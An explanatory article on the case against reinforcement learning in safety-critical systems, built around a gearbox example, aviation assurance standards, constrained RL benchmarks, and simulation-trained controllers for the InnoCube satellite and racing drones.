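# Why reinforcement learning is considered unsuitable for safety-critical systems, and how simulation and formal methods answer the objection

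## What is reinforcement learning, and what does a safety-critical system demand?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, observes the result and receives a reward, a number that scores the action. Over many attempts, the agent learns which actions earn the most reward. RL first drew wide attention through programs that play the board game Go. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) also lists driving, manufacturing, trading and healthcare among RL's applications.

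Engineers of aircraft, vehicles, spacecraft and industrial plants have long regarded reinforcement learning (RL) as unfit for systems on which lives depend. Its defenders have responded by training and testing the agent in simulation, proving mathematical statements about what it has learned, and adding simpler components that can block or override it. The dispute is about how an RL agent comes to behave as it does, and what an engineer has to show before a safety-critical system may enter service.

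### A gearbox that learns to shift

In *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA technical memorandum, van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) used an automatic gearbox to try out ways of verifying RL. They call the gearbox a toy example, and its small size makes it convenient here.

The gearbox controller reads a state made up of three whole numbers: the speed of the car, the engine revs in steps of 500 rpm, and the current gear. Its possible actions are to shift up, shift down, or stay in gear. At each step, the controller reads the state and picks an action, the car responds, and the controller receives a reward and the next state. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, and training improves it.

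Van Wesel and Goodloe chose the rewards so that the car would learn to accelerate. The controller gets a big reward when the car reaches 30 metres per second, divided by the time it took. Along the way, small rewards that depend on the current speed guide the controller. It gets a big penalty if the car has not reached 30 metres per second after 40 seconds, and another for any action that would break the gearbox, such as shifting down at high revs.

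The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. This is only roughly true for the gearbox, because the slope of the road and the driver's foot on the accelerator also affect the next speed, and neither is among the three numbers the controller receives.

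In *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), as in most of the field, the goal is a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward 20 steps away counts for about 36% as much as an immediate one. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over all the runs that chance could produce while the agent follows the policy. The penalty for a broken gearbox goes into the same sum as the reward for speed, so it discourages breakage but doesn't rule it out.

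The gearbox learns by Q-learning, one of the simplest RL algorithms. The controller keeps a table with one entry, $Q(s,a)$, for every pair of state and action. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this quantity as the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy thereafter; Q-learning estimates it for the best possible policy. After each step the controller nudges one entry towards what it has just experienced:

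$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves an entry. Suppose the entry for "shift up" in some state is 10, the shift earns a reward of 1, and the best entry in the next state is 20. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the new estimate is $1 + 0.95 \times 20 = 20$, and the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 11. If speeds run from 0 to 30, revs from 1,000 to 6,000 and gears from first to fifth, the whole table has 5,115 entries. A drone that steers by camera has far too many states for a table, so engineers use a neural network instead, and the method is then called deep RL.

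An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never find out whether its low entries were wrong. An agent therefore has to balance exploitation (taking the best action it knows) against exploration (trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know). The gearbox controller uses the simplest method, ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest entry, and with probability ε it picks one at random, so it occasionally makes a shift that no driver would make.

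### What conventional assurance asks for

Van Wesel and Goodloe call a system "safety-critical" if it could endanger human life or the environment. Civil aviation has a narrower definition. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on showing that the systems of large aeroplanes are safe, defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure would be catastrophic if it happened when the aircraft needed the function.

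Assurance starts with hazards. Engineers go through each function of the aircraft, work out what would happen if it failed or misbehaved, and grade each failure condition by severity. The grade determines how rare the condition has to be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
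| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The bottom row is the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours.

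The billion-hour figure rests on rough assumptions. According to the FAA, British regulators arrived at it while certifying Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for those systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The figure therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA does not treat it as a goal for the accident rate. Meeting it is also not enough. Designers must assume that any single failure will happen, however unlikely it is, and ensure that it is not catastrophic. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ also counts for little if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

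Probabilities of this kind suit parts that break or wear out, whereas software goes wrong because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code. Engineers can find such mistakes in a simple system by testing it exhaustively. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex system, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Manufacturers may then rely on development assurance, a planned and documented process for finding and correcting errors. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous the process has to be.

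This process depends on traceability. Engineers derive requirements for each system from the requirements for the aircraft, then requirements for each piece of software from those for the system, and they justify each step. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an article in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that developers connect what the software does to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. They also examine how it behaves with failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

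Van Wesel and Goodloe wrote eight requirements for the gearbox:

- R1 and R2: the controller does not shift down in first gear or up in fifth.
- R3 and R4: it does not push the engine above 6,000 rpm, or below 1,000 rpm in any gear but first.
- R5 and R6: it does not shift twice in immediate succession, and does not shift "too quickly".
- R7 and R8: learning converges, and does so at a bounded rate.

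In a hand-written controller, R1 would correspond to a line of code that discards any request for a downshift in first gear. A reviewer can point to the line, and a tester can exercise it at every engine speed. R6 needs more work, since "too quickly" is not something that anyone can test. Van Wesel and Goodloe make it precise by demanding a minimum number of steps, η, between one shift and the next. (Once η is at least 1, R5 is redundant.)

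The rewards do not fully match the requirements. They discourage shifts that would break the gearbox, which partly addresses R3, but van Wesel and Goodloe mention no penalty for shifting twice in a row. Even with one, the controller could not easily learn to avoid doing so, because a policy that reads only speed, revs and gear has no record of when the last shift took place and cannot detect when it is about to break R5.

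Any verification also rests on assumptions. Van Wesel and Goodloe assume, among other things, that no slope is steeper than 20%, that the engine and gearbox work, and that the sensors are accurate to within 5%. With a 5% error, the sensor may read 5,700 rpm when the engine is running at 6,000, so a controller that has to respect R3 must treat 5,700 as the limit.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

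Engineers can stop the learning when training ends, which leaves a frozen policy, or let it continue in service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static once in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Whether evidence gathered before deployment still applies afterwards depends on this difference.

With its table frozen and its random actions switched off, the gearbox always picks the action with the highest entry, so the same state always produces the same action. An engineer can then prove R1 by checking that "shift down" does not have the highest entry in any of the 341 states in which the car is in first gear. This check is a complete proof, and a computer can finish it in an instant.

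Suppose the controller keeps learning, and that in one of those 341 states "stay" has a value of 10.0 and "shift down" has a value of 9.9. A slow climb up a hill lowers the value of "stay" to 9.8. The next time the car is in that state, the controller tries to shift down in first gear, so R1 no longer holds, although nobody has changed the code. The proof was correct, but it covered only the table as it was before the update. Test results also stop applying, because they record how one particular policy behaved. The problem is harder to contain with a neural network, because one update changes weights that the network uses in many states, so the engineer cannot simply go back to the one entry that changed.

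Some evidence remains valid as the controller keeps learning. Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning converges under certain conditions, and van Wesel and Goodloe point out that such a proof holds for arbitrary data, whatever a particular controller has learned. But the table converges towards the highest expected reward, and a policy that earns it may still violate R5. Engineers can also repeat a check after every update, and for a small table van Wesel and Goodloe suggest re-examining only the states that have changed. This amounts to a new proof each time, which the car has to carry out while driving.

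According to the FAA, a manufacturer may collect data in service, retrain the policy offline and install the new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance again. If the policy changes continuously in operation, nobody can qualify each version, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA considers this a research topic and thinks it may need new regulations. For now, a policy that is frozen before deployment is the realistic candidate for certification in civil aviation.

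### Safety properties and safe sets

Many of the most important requirements are safety properties, which Könighofer and colleagues define as stating that something bad never happens. Any violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps. R3 is an example, because a single moment at 6,100 rpm violates it, whatever the car does later. "The car eventually reaches 30 metres per second" is not a safety property, because a car that has not yet reached that speed might still do so. Adding a 40-second deadline makes it one, since a car that has not reached 30 metres per second by then has violated the requirement.

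When the effects of an action are uncertain, engineers may have to settle for a weaker, probabilistic requirement. Van Wesel and Goodloe give the example of requiring that the probability of the gearbox driving the engine over 6,000 rpm be at most 10⁻⁵. No single run can refute such a requirement. They don't say whether the figure applies per shift, per journey or per hour, which an aviation engineer would want to know before comparing it with the table of severities.

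Avoiding the states that violate a requirement is not enough to keep a system safe. Suppose the car is descending a steep hill in second gear at 5,900 rpm, one step after its last shift. It has broken no requirement yet, but the revs are climbing and R6 forbids another shift for several steps. The controller will break R6 if it shifts up and R3 if it waits. Könighofer and colleagues call a state dangerous when the environment can force a violation from there, whatever the agent does.

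The safe set consists of the states from which the controller can always keep the system out of unsafe states. From each state in the set, at least one action keeps the system in the set whatever the environment does, so a controller that starts there and chooses correctly can stay there indefinitely. Which states are in the set depends on the model. For example, a car at 5,900 rpm might be inside the safe set if the engineer assumes that the road is flat and the driver lifts off the accelerator, but outside it under other assumptions.

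### The three objections

Engineers who reject RL for safety-critical systems make three main objections. An RL agent learns by exploration, which means taking actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. The resulting policy is a large set of learned numbers, and engineers cannot verify its behaviour against requirements the way they verify ordinary code. It is also hard to bound how often the policy will fail and how much harm its failures will do.

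## Why is learning by trial and error dangerous?

Safety engineers want a machine to behave predictably at all times, but an agent can behave unpredictably while it explores. Van Wesel and Goodloe call this the predictability/exploration conflict. Limiting exploration makes the system safer, but they warn that it can severely limit what the agent learns.

### Random shifts in a moving car

Suppose the gearbox controller makes ten decisions a second and explores 1% of the time. It makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and 360 are random. With three possible actions, about 120 of the random choices are downshifts, or one every 30 seconds. Most of these do little harm. Some match what the controller would have done anyway, and others briefly interrupt acceleration. But the random choices don't depend on the state of the car, so a downshift can come at 5,800 rpm or in a wet bend.

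If one random downshift in a thousand wrecks the gearbox, the car loses a gearbox about every eight hours. Exploring less can make wrecks rare enough, but the controller then learns almost nothing from exploring. To keep wrecks to at most one per billion hours, which is aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, the engineer has to cut the exploration rate ε from 1% to about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. At that rate, the controller makes one random choice in 38 years of nonstop driving.

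Many deep RL agents instead explore by drawing each action at random from a distribution produced by a neural network. The network outputs a probability for each action, or a spread of values for something continuous like a steering angle. The distribution is wide early in training, when the network has learned almost nothing, and usually narrows as training goes on.

### Learning from failures

An agent that learns only from its own experience has to fail to learn which actions cause failure. In the gearbox table, the entry for an action in a given state changes only after the controller takes that action in that state. Suppose the car is in third gear at 5,500 rpm, and the entries for that state start at 10 for "shift down" and 9 for "stay". Nothing in the table marks the downshift as dangerous. The controller shifts down, breaks the gearbox and receives a penalty of 100. With a learning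 rate of 0.1, and no future reward because the run is over, the entry for "shift down" drops from 10 to −1. From then on, the controller prefers to stay in third.

That lesson applies to only one state. The entry for a downshift at 6,000 rpm is separate and has not changed, so the controller may have to break another gearbox to correct it. A neural network does better because an update after one failure also changes its output in similar states, but it still needs some failures to generalise from. Rare failures are a bigger problem. If an action leads to disaster once in a thousand times, the agent has to take it a thousand times on average to see the first disaster, and until then it has only seen the action turn out fine.

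OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced simulated tasks for research on this problem, describes the goal as a self-driving car that can learn to avoid accidents without experiencing them. An engineer who already knows which actions are dangerous can block them during learning. Engineers can also move the exploration into a simulator, where mistakes can't break a real gearbox, but the policy then has to work in a real car.

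Switching exploration off after training does not make the policy safe either. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an agent which always takes the best action it knows may still choose an unsafe one. Its estimates can be wrong, especially in states it seldom visited. Suppose the controller tried a risky downshift once during training, no harm followed, and it recorded a high value. With exploration off, it repeats the downshift every time it returns to that state, whereas an exploring controller would sometimes try something else.

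Better estimates would not solve the whole problem, because even an agent that knows the risks exactly may find them worth taking.

### Putting a price on failure

The simplest way to discourage dangerous actions is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong, as van Wesel and Goodloe do for shifts that would break the gearbox. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose that holding second gear a little longer earns an extra reward of 1 but carries a 0.001 chance of wrecking the engine, and that the penalty for a wrecked engine is 500. The expected gain is

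$$1 - 0.001 \times 500 = 0.5$$

so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the risk. Over a thousand such shifts it collects 1,000 in extra reward, loses 500 in penalties on average, and wrecks about one engine. Nothing has gone wrong with the learning. In general, the agent accepts a risk whenever

$$g > p \times C$$

where $g$ is the gain, $p$ the probability of the failure and $C$ the penalty.

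Raising the penalty to 2,000 makes this shift unattractive, since the expected loss is then 2. But a manoeuvre with the same gain and a risk of 1 in 10,000 has an expected loss of only 0.2, so the agent accepts it. With any finite penalty, the agent will still accept some level of risk for a large enough gain. To deter a one-in-a-billion risk taken for a gain of 1, the penalty has to exceed a billion.

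Discounting weakens the penalty further when the damage comes late. At ten decisions a second, a failure five seconds after the shift is 50 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2,000 counts for only about 154. Multiplying that by the 0.001 risk gives an expected penalty of about 0.15, so the agent goes back to holding second gear.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, argues that an agent may fail to learn anything if the penalty for unsafe behaviour is too severe, and learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too mild. No formula converts a safety requirement into the right penalty before training starts, so the engineer has to guess, train the agent and check the result. The paper also argues that a fixed penalty does not make the agent meet the safety requirement during training, even if the final policy is safe.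 The gearbox controller, for example, receives its penalty only after the gearbox has broken.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated tasks with three levels of difficulty each, to measure how well a penalty prevents unsafe behaviour. In one task, a small robot travels between goals while avoiding hazards. In another, a spider-like robot walks while keeping certain legs off the floor. The robots learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard deep RL algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. Unsafe behaviour incurred a cost, and Tomilin and colleagues called a final policy safe if its average cost per episode (one run of the task) stayed below 25.

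PPO that ignored costs ended up safe on two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, one at the middle level and none at the hardest. Subtracting the costs from the reward raised these numbers to seven, three and two, so the penalty helped most at the easiest level.

### Limiting the average cost

Ray and colleagues want engineers to stop mixing safety into the reward and to state it as a separate limit. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost $c_t$ to the reward $r_t$ at each step. The agent then has to solve

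$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

In the simplest version, $c_t$ is 1 when something unsafe happens at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The limit $d$ is then the highest average number of unsafe steps per episode that the engineer will tolerate. The engineer sets this limit directly and doesn't have to decide how much acceleration would justify a broken gearbox.

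Keeping the reward and the cost separate has another advantage, according to Ray and colleagues. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building. They acknowledge the criticism that somebody still has to write the cost function correctly. The limit on cost does not cover a hazard that the engineer forgets to include.

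Lagrangian methods, the most common way of solving the problem, turn the limit back into a penalty but let its size vary during training. Writing $J_r$ for the expected reward and $J_c$ for the expected cost, they look for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of cost. Suppose the limit is 25 and the latest batch of episodes had an average cost of 40. The algorithm raises $\lambda$, and the next updates put more weight on safety. If a later batch has an average cost of 10, the algorithm lowers $\lambda$ and the agent can take more risks for reward. The engineer therefore doesn't have to guess the penalty. But $\lambda$ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, and the adjustments can push the policy back and forth across it. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained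 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that on *Bullet Safety Gym*, another set of simulated robot tasks, most of the algorithms tried struggled to find a consistently safe policy because of oscillations near the limit.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to keep the policy within the cost limit at every update. It searches only policies close to the current one, because the data just collected still give a reasonable estimate of their reward and cost. Among these, it searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. The estimates can be wrong, so the new policy may still exceed the limit.

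A policy that meets the limit exactly can still produce disasters, because the limit applies to an average. If 99 journeys each have a cost of zero and one has a cost of 2,500, the average is 25, so the policy meets a limit of 25. Similarly, if an engineer allows an average of one wrecked gearbox per 100,000 journeys, a fleet of a million cars, each making two journeys a day, can wreck 20 gearboxes every day without breaking the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, consider constrained MDPs often inappropriate for highly safety-critical uses because they enforce safety only in expectation, which does not rule out unsafe events.

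Setting the limit to zero does not guarantee safety, because the algorithm has to estimate the expected cost from the episodes it has seen. Costs are never negative, so a true expected cost of zero would mean that the probability of an unsafe event is zero. But a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster will almost always get through a batch of a thousand episodes at no cost, and the algorithm will treat it as perfectly safe.

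Researchers have also tried limits aimed at the bad cases. Ray and colleagues mention capping the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a given figure, and capping the average cost of the worst episodes. In the example of the 100 journeys, the worst 1% have an average cost of 2,500, so a cap of 25 on that average would reject the policy. These limits suit safety better, but the agent needs to go through enough of its worst episodes to estimate whether it meets them. Tomilin and colleagues describe the ordinary limit on expected cost as the most widely used, and they tested only that kind.

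Experiments show the gap between the average and the individual episode. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports a test of PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with an adjustable λ, on a simulated car. Exploration was off, so the policy always took its preferred action. The car exceeded the cost limit in 20.8% of 1,200 episodes and went above four times the limit in 13.2%, nearly two-thirds of the episodes that broke it. Staying within the limit most of the time but occasionally going far beyond it is bad behavior for a vehicle, though longer training might have improved these policies, which had trained for only one or two million steps on a single task.

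### What training costs

An agent can cause a lot of damage during training even if its final policy is safe. Ray and colleagues therefore measured unsafe events throughout training in Safety Gym, which they built for the purpose. Its three simulated robots (a simple point-like robot, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker) have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazard zones, fragile vases and moving obstacles. The layout changes every episode. For each training run, Ray and colleagues divided the total cost, their measure of unsafe events, by the number of steps.

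The table gives averages over 18 environments, scaled so that PPO without any constraint scores 1. TRPO is an older relative of PPO.

| Algorithm | Reward of final policy | Final policy's excess over the cost limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

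The Lagrangian agents finished training almost within the limit, but during training they incurred about a quarter of the unconstrained agent's cost per step. Not all of this cost counts as a failure of the method, because a limit above zero permits some unsafe events. Their final policies earned only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained agent's reward. CPO kept most of the reward but did much worse on both measures of safety. This surprised Ray and colleagues, because CPO was designed to enforce the limit throughout training.

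These results date from 2019. In the more recent CRAX, which took some of its tasks from a successor to Safety Gym, Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps. At ten decisions a second, that would take about 19 months of nonstop operation, and a gearbox controller that explored 1% of the time would make five million random choices. Agents that need this much experience have many opportunities to do damage.

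PPO-Lagrangian produced the safest final policies of the seven constrained or penalised methods in CRAX. They met the cost limit on 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, failing only on one task at the easiest level, but earned low rewards. P3O, which increases the penalty on costs when the agent breaks the limit, earned higher rewards. It was the highest-scoring safe method on 8 of the 24 combinations, more than any other method. But an engineer who chose P3O for its rewards would have ended up with an unsafe policy on 7 of the 24, even after 500 million steps of training.

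The robots in these comparisons received clean measurements of their own motion and surroundings. When Tomilin and colleagues gave them camera images instead, the agents earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit. On five of the eight tasks, none of the methods they tried learned a meaningful policy from images.

Companies also use RL to train language-model agents that run code and use software tools, and these agents can affect real computer systems if their training environments do not contain them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its research environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a recent security incident and early evidence that an upcoming model might have critical cyberattack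 capabilities. The incident happened during an evaluation, not training, but the company concluded that developing and testing more capable models internally had become riskier. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

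## Does training in a simulator remove the danger?

Engineers usually address the danger of exploration by training the controller in a simulator instead of on the real machine. The gearbox controller, for example, makes its random shifts in simulation, and engineers install only the frozen policy in the car.

Simulation also supplies the amount of experience that deep RL needs. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite controller that trained for a billion simulated steps in its last stage of training alone. The controller makes one decision a second, so the same training in orbit would have taken almost 32 years.

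Training in a simulator answers the safety objection only as far as the simulator matches the real system. A policy that behaves well in simulation may behave badly in the real system, a difference engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

### From simulator to satellite

The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kg and has been in orbit since January 2025. It turns using three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. Once a second, the policy, a small neural network, takes 39 numbers as input, including the satellite's distance from its target direction, its rate of turn and the speeds of the wheels, and outputs a torque for each wheel.

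Djebko and colleagues built the simulator from component specifications, subsystem measurements, and a computer-aided design model that gave the satellite's resistance to turning. To calibrate the simulated sensors, they put a copy of the satellite's hardware in a vacuum chamber and cooled it. They then switched off the pumps and coolers, whose vibration and magnetic fields would have disturbed the readings, and recorded the sensors while the hardware warmed up. The recordings showed an offset that stays roughly constant during a manoeuvre and noise that changes with every reading. The simulator adds both kinds of error to the agent's observations, drawing them from a spread 20% wider than the measured one.

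Some of InnoCube's properties became clear only after launch. The satellite was more magnetic than its builders expected, so the Earth's magnetic field kept twisting it. The team estimated the effect from flight data and used the satellite's electromagnets to counteract it.

Between training and deployment, engineers usually test the policy on real hardware on the ground. These tests can show, for example, whether the onboard computer is fast enough. InnoCube's takes about 38 milliseconds of the one second available to run the network. An earlier project, HOPAS, planned to try an RL-based controller on a European Space Agency satellite, but its full AI control loop ran only in simulation and on the ground.

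InnoCube's policy first controlled the satellite on 30 October 2025, in a test that the University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) announced as a world first. The policy brought all three axes to within 1° of the target in 114 seconds. The operators had tightened the safety limits after uploading it, so it had only about 15% of the wheel torque available in training. The team then trained it further under the new limits.

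On 17 December the retrained policy made the same 120° turn six times in a row. Djebko and colleagues also ran these turns in the simulator, so the results can be compared directly. The simulated satellite settled within 1° of its target in 36 to 38 seconds. The real one reached its target every time, but took between 44 and 96 seconds. Its average was 69 seconds, almost twice as long as in the simulator.

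The real reaction wheels had two faults that the simulator did not include. When turning slowly, they sometimes did not respond to commands for several seconds and then jumped in speed. They could also take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. The policy coped with both faults. InnoCube's conventional controller reached the 1° target on only three of seven manoeuvres, but its designers had never tuned it for that accuracy, so we can learn little about the merits of RL from the comparison.

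Testing the policy on this satellite was also relatively safe. If InnoCube had turned faster than 20° per second, a separate monitor would have switched off the policy and left the satellite to drift. It has solar panels on all its long sides, so it can tumble without running out of power. An airliner cannot safely go without a controller while somebody on the ground fixes the problem.

### Where the gap comes from

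A simulator uses transition probabilities $P_{\text{sim}}(s'|s,a)$ to approximate those of the real system, $P_{\text{real}}(s'|s,a)$, which nobody knows exactly. Training selects the policy with the highest reward under $P_{\text{sim}}$, so a small error in the simulator can matter a great deal.

Suppose the simulated gearbox shifts instantly, while the real one takes 0.2 seconds. Shifting late gives better acceleration, so the agent learns to wait until 5,900 rpm, just below the limit of 6,000. In the real car, the revs rise by 1,500 rpm per second, so they reach 6,200 before the gearbox responds. A human engineer might have left a margin for such surprises, but the agent learned not to because a margin only reduced its reward in the simulator.

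Common sources of the gap include delays and unmodelled dynamics, like those of InnoCube's wheels. Real sensors also drift, saturate and fail. Contact is hard to simulate because a slight change in friction can determine whether a robot's foot grips the floor or slips. A driving simulator also needs a model of other drivers. If the simulated drivers always brake for a merging car, the agent may learn to merge in front of real drivers who won't brake.

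Better measurements can narrow the gap, as they did for InnoCube, but some error always remains.

### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation deals with the remaining error by training the policy in many slightly different simulators. At the start of each episode, the computer draws the uncertain parameters $\xi$ (masses, delays, friction, sensor noise) from a distribution $p(\xi)$ that the engineer has chosen. The agent then has to find one policy that does well across the whole distribution:

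$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

Here $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in a simulator with parameters $\xi$. The engineer hopes the real system will behave like another simulator drawn from the distribution.

In the gearbox, the engineer might vary the delay between 0 and 0.4 seconds. At 1,500 rpm per second, the longest delay adds 600 rpm, so a policy that is safe throughout the range must shift by 5,400 rpm. If the real delay is 0.1 seconds, the car could have waited until 5,850 rpm, so it loses some acceleration on every shift. If the real delay is 0.6 seconds, the revs reach 6,300 rpm and the policy still fails.

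The method therefore assumes that the range includes the real value. It also assumes that the equations have the right form, since varying the friction in a model doesn't add wind gusts that the model leaves out. The objective is an average, so training may favor a policy that breaks the gearbox in a few rare draws if it earns more reward in the rest.

In training, Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's resistance to turning by 15% in each direction and let the correction for its magnetism be wrong by up to 25%. They had expected to make this correction with two sets of electromagnets, but running both at once would have required a software change that the project dropped for safety reasons. Although one set was too weak to cancel the magnetism completely, the remaining error was still within the 25%. The policy had not trained on anything like the faults in the reaction wheels, however.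 It handled them, but nobody could have relied on that before the flight.

Wider randomisation ranges protect against more surprises but reduce performance. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) describes a single neural network that flew racing drones of two sizes at up to 10 metres per second. More randomisation at first made the controllers more robust, but too much reduced their speed. The shared network also performed slightly worse than networks trained for one drone, though it transferred better between the two sizes.

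### Adding wind

An engineer can also test the policy under conditions missing from its training, then add the ones that cause problems to the training. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated delivery drone as part of a method for finding hazards in learned policies. They trained the drone with PPO for 20 million steps, then had it fly around a tree 20 times in each of several wind conditions.

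| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone succeeded in 90% of its flights past a cluster of three trees with no wind. It came closer than the required 0.25 metres even when passing a single tree in calm air, but this did not count as a failure because it didn't crash.

One response is to restrict the drone to conditions in which its policy is considered safe. Senczyszyn and colleagues judged those to be winds of up to 4.5 metres per second and obstacles like those in its training. The other response is to retrain the policy, which they did by adding stages of increasingly strong wind, with 3 million steps in each, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, a set of slides by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), reports that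 adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%.

That is a large improvement, but the evidence for it is thin. The slides don't give the number of flights behind the 95%, and the later paper leaves out the retraining results. If the figure comes from another 20 flights, one of them failed, and the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. The retrained drone also flew in the same simulator it had trained in. The result shows that RL can learn to handle wind once developers think to simulate it, but not how the drone would fly in real wind, which swirls around trees.

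### Racing against human champions

Drone racing provides evidence from real hardware, at speeds where small simulator errors matter. In 2022, Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level human pilots in head-to-head races. It used a deep RL policy to fly an indoor track at up to about 22 metres per second. Its developers had trained part of its perception using an external motion-tracking system.

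A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 did not allow such outside help. Each drone had one camera and its own motion sensors, and had to fly two laps through 11 gates in a hall it could not map precisely beforehand. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, from Delft University of Technology, which beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its fastest run took 16.56 seconds. The win in the final was less impressive than it sounds, because the organisers' results show no finishing time for either the drone or the human.

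The Delft team trained its policies with PPO in a simplified simulator and varied many of the drone's physical parameters by 40% or 50%. The policy sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. On the drone's fastest lap, the forces and motor speeds sometimes went beyond the 30% variation used in the team's simulated tests, but it still finished.

Bahnam and colleagues also flew each policy 100 times in simulation and compared the results with real flights. The average lap times closely matched, but the crash rates matched much less well. Real drones sometimes crashed because the vision system misjudged their position, and the simulator did not model those errors accurately. Guido de Croon, one of the developers, told Live Science (*World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*) that training had involved no simulated vision. Instead, the policy received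 an estimate of the drone's position and motion. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough to train a fast policy but too crude to estimate how often that policy will fail.

The team discovered several of these failures when drones crashed. One policy produced thrusts of up to 7 g, which together with vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit. The false readings corrupted the drone's position estimate, and two of four flights crashed. The engineers then changed the software to fall back on a physics model whenever the accelerometer reached its limit, and the next three flights succeeded. In another case, camera cables bent under hard acceleration and touched other electronics, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten recorded flights. Two of those flights crashed.

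By training in simulation, the team avoided millions of practice runs with real drones, but it did not learn what a saturated accelerometer or a loose cable would do. A racing team can find this out by breaking a few drones, which is not an option with passenger aircraft.

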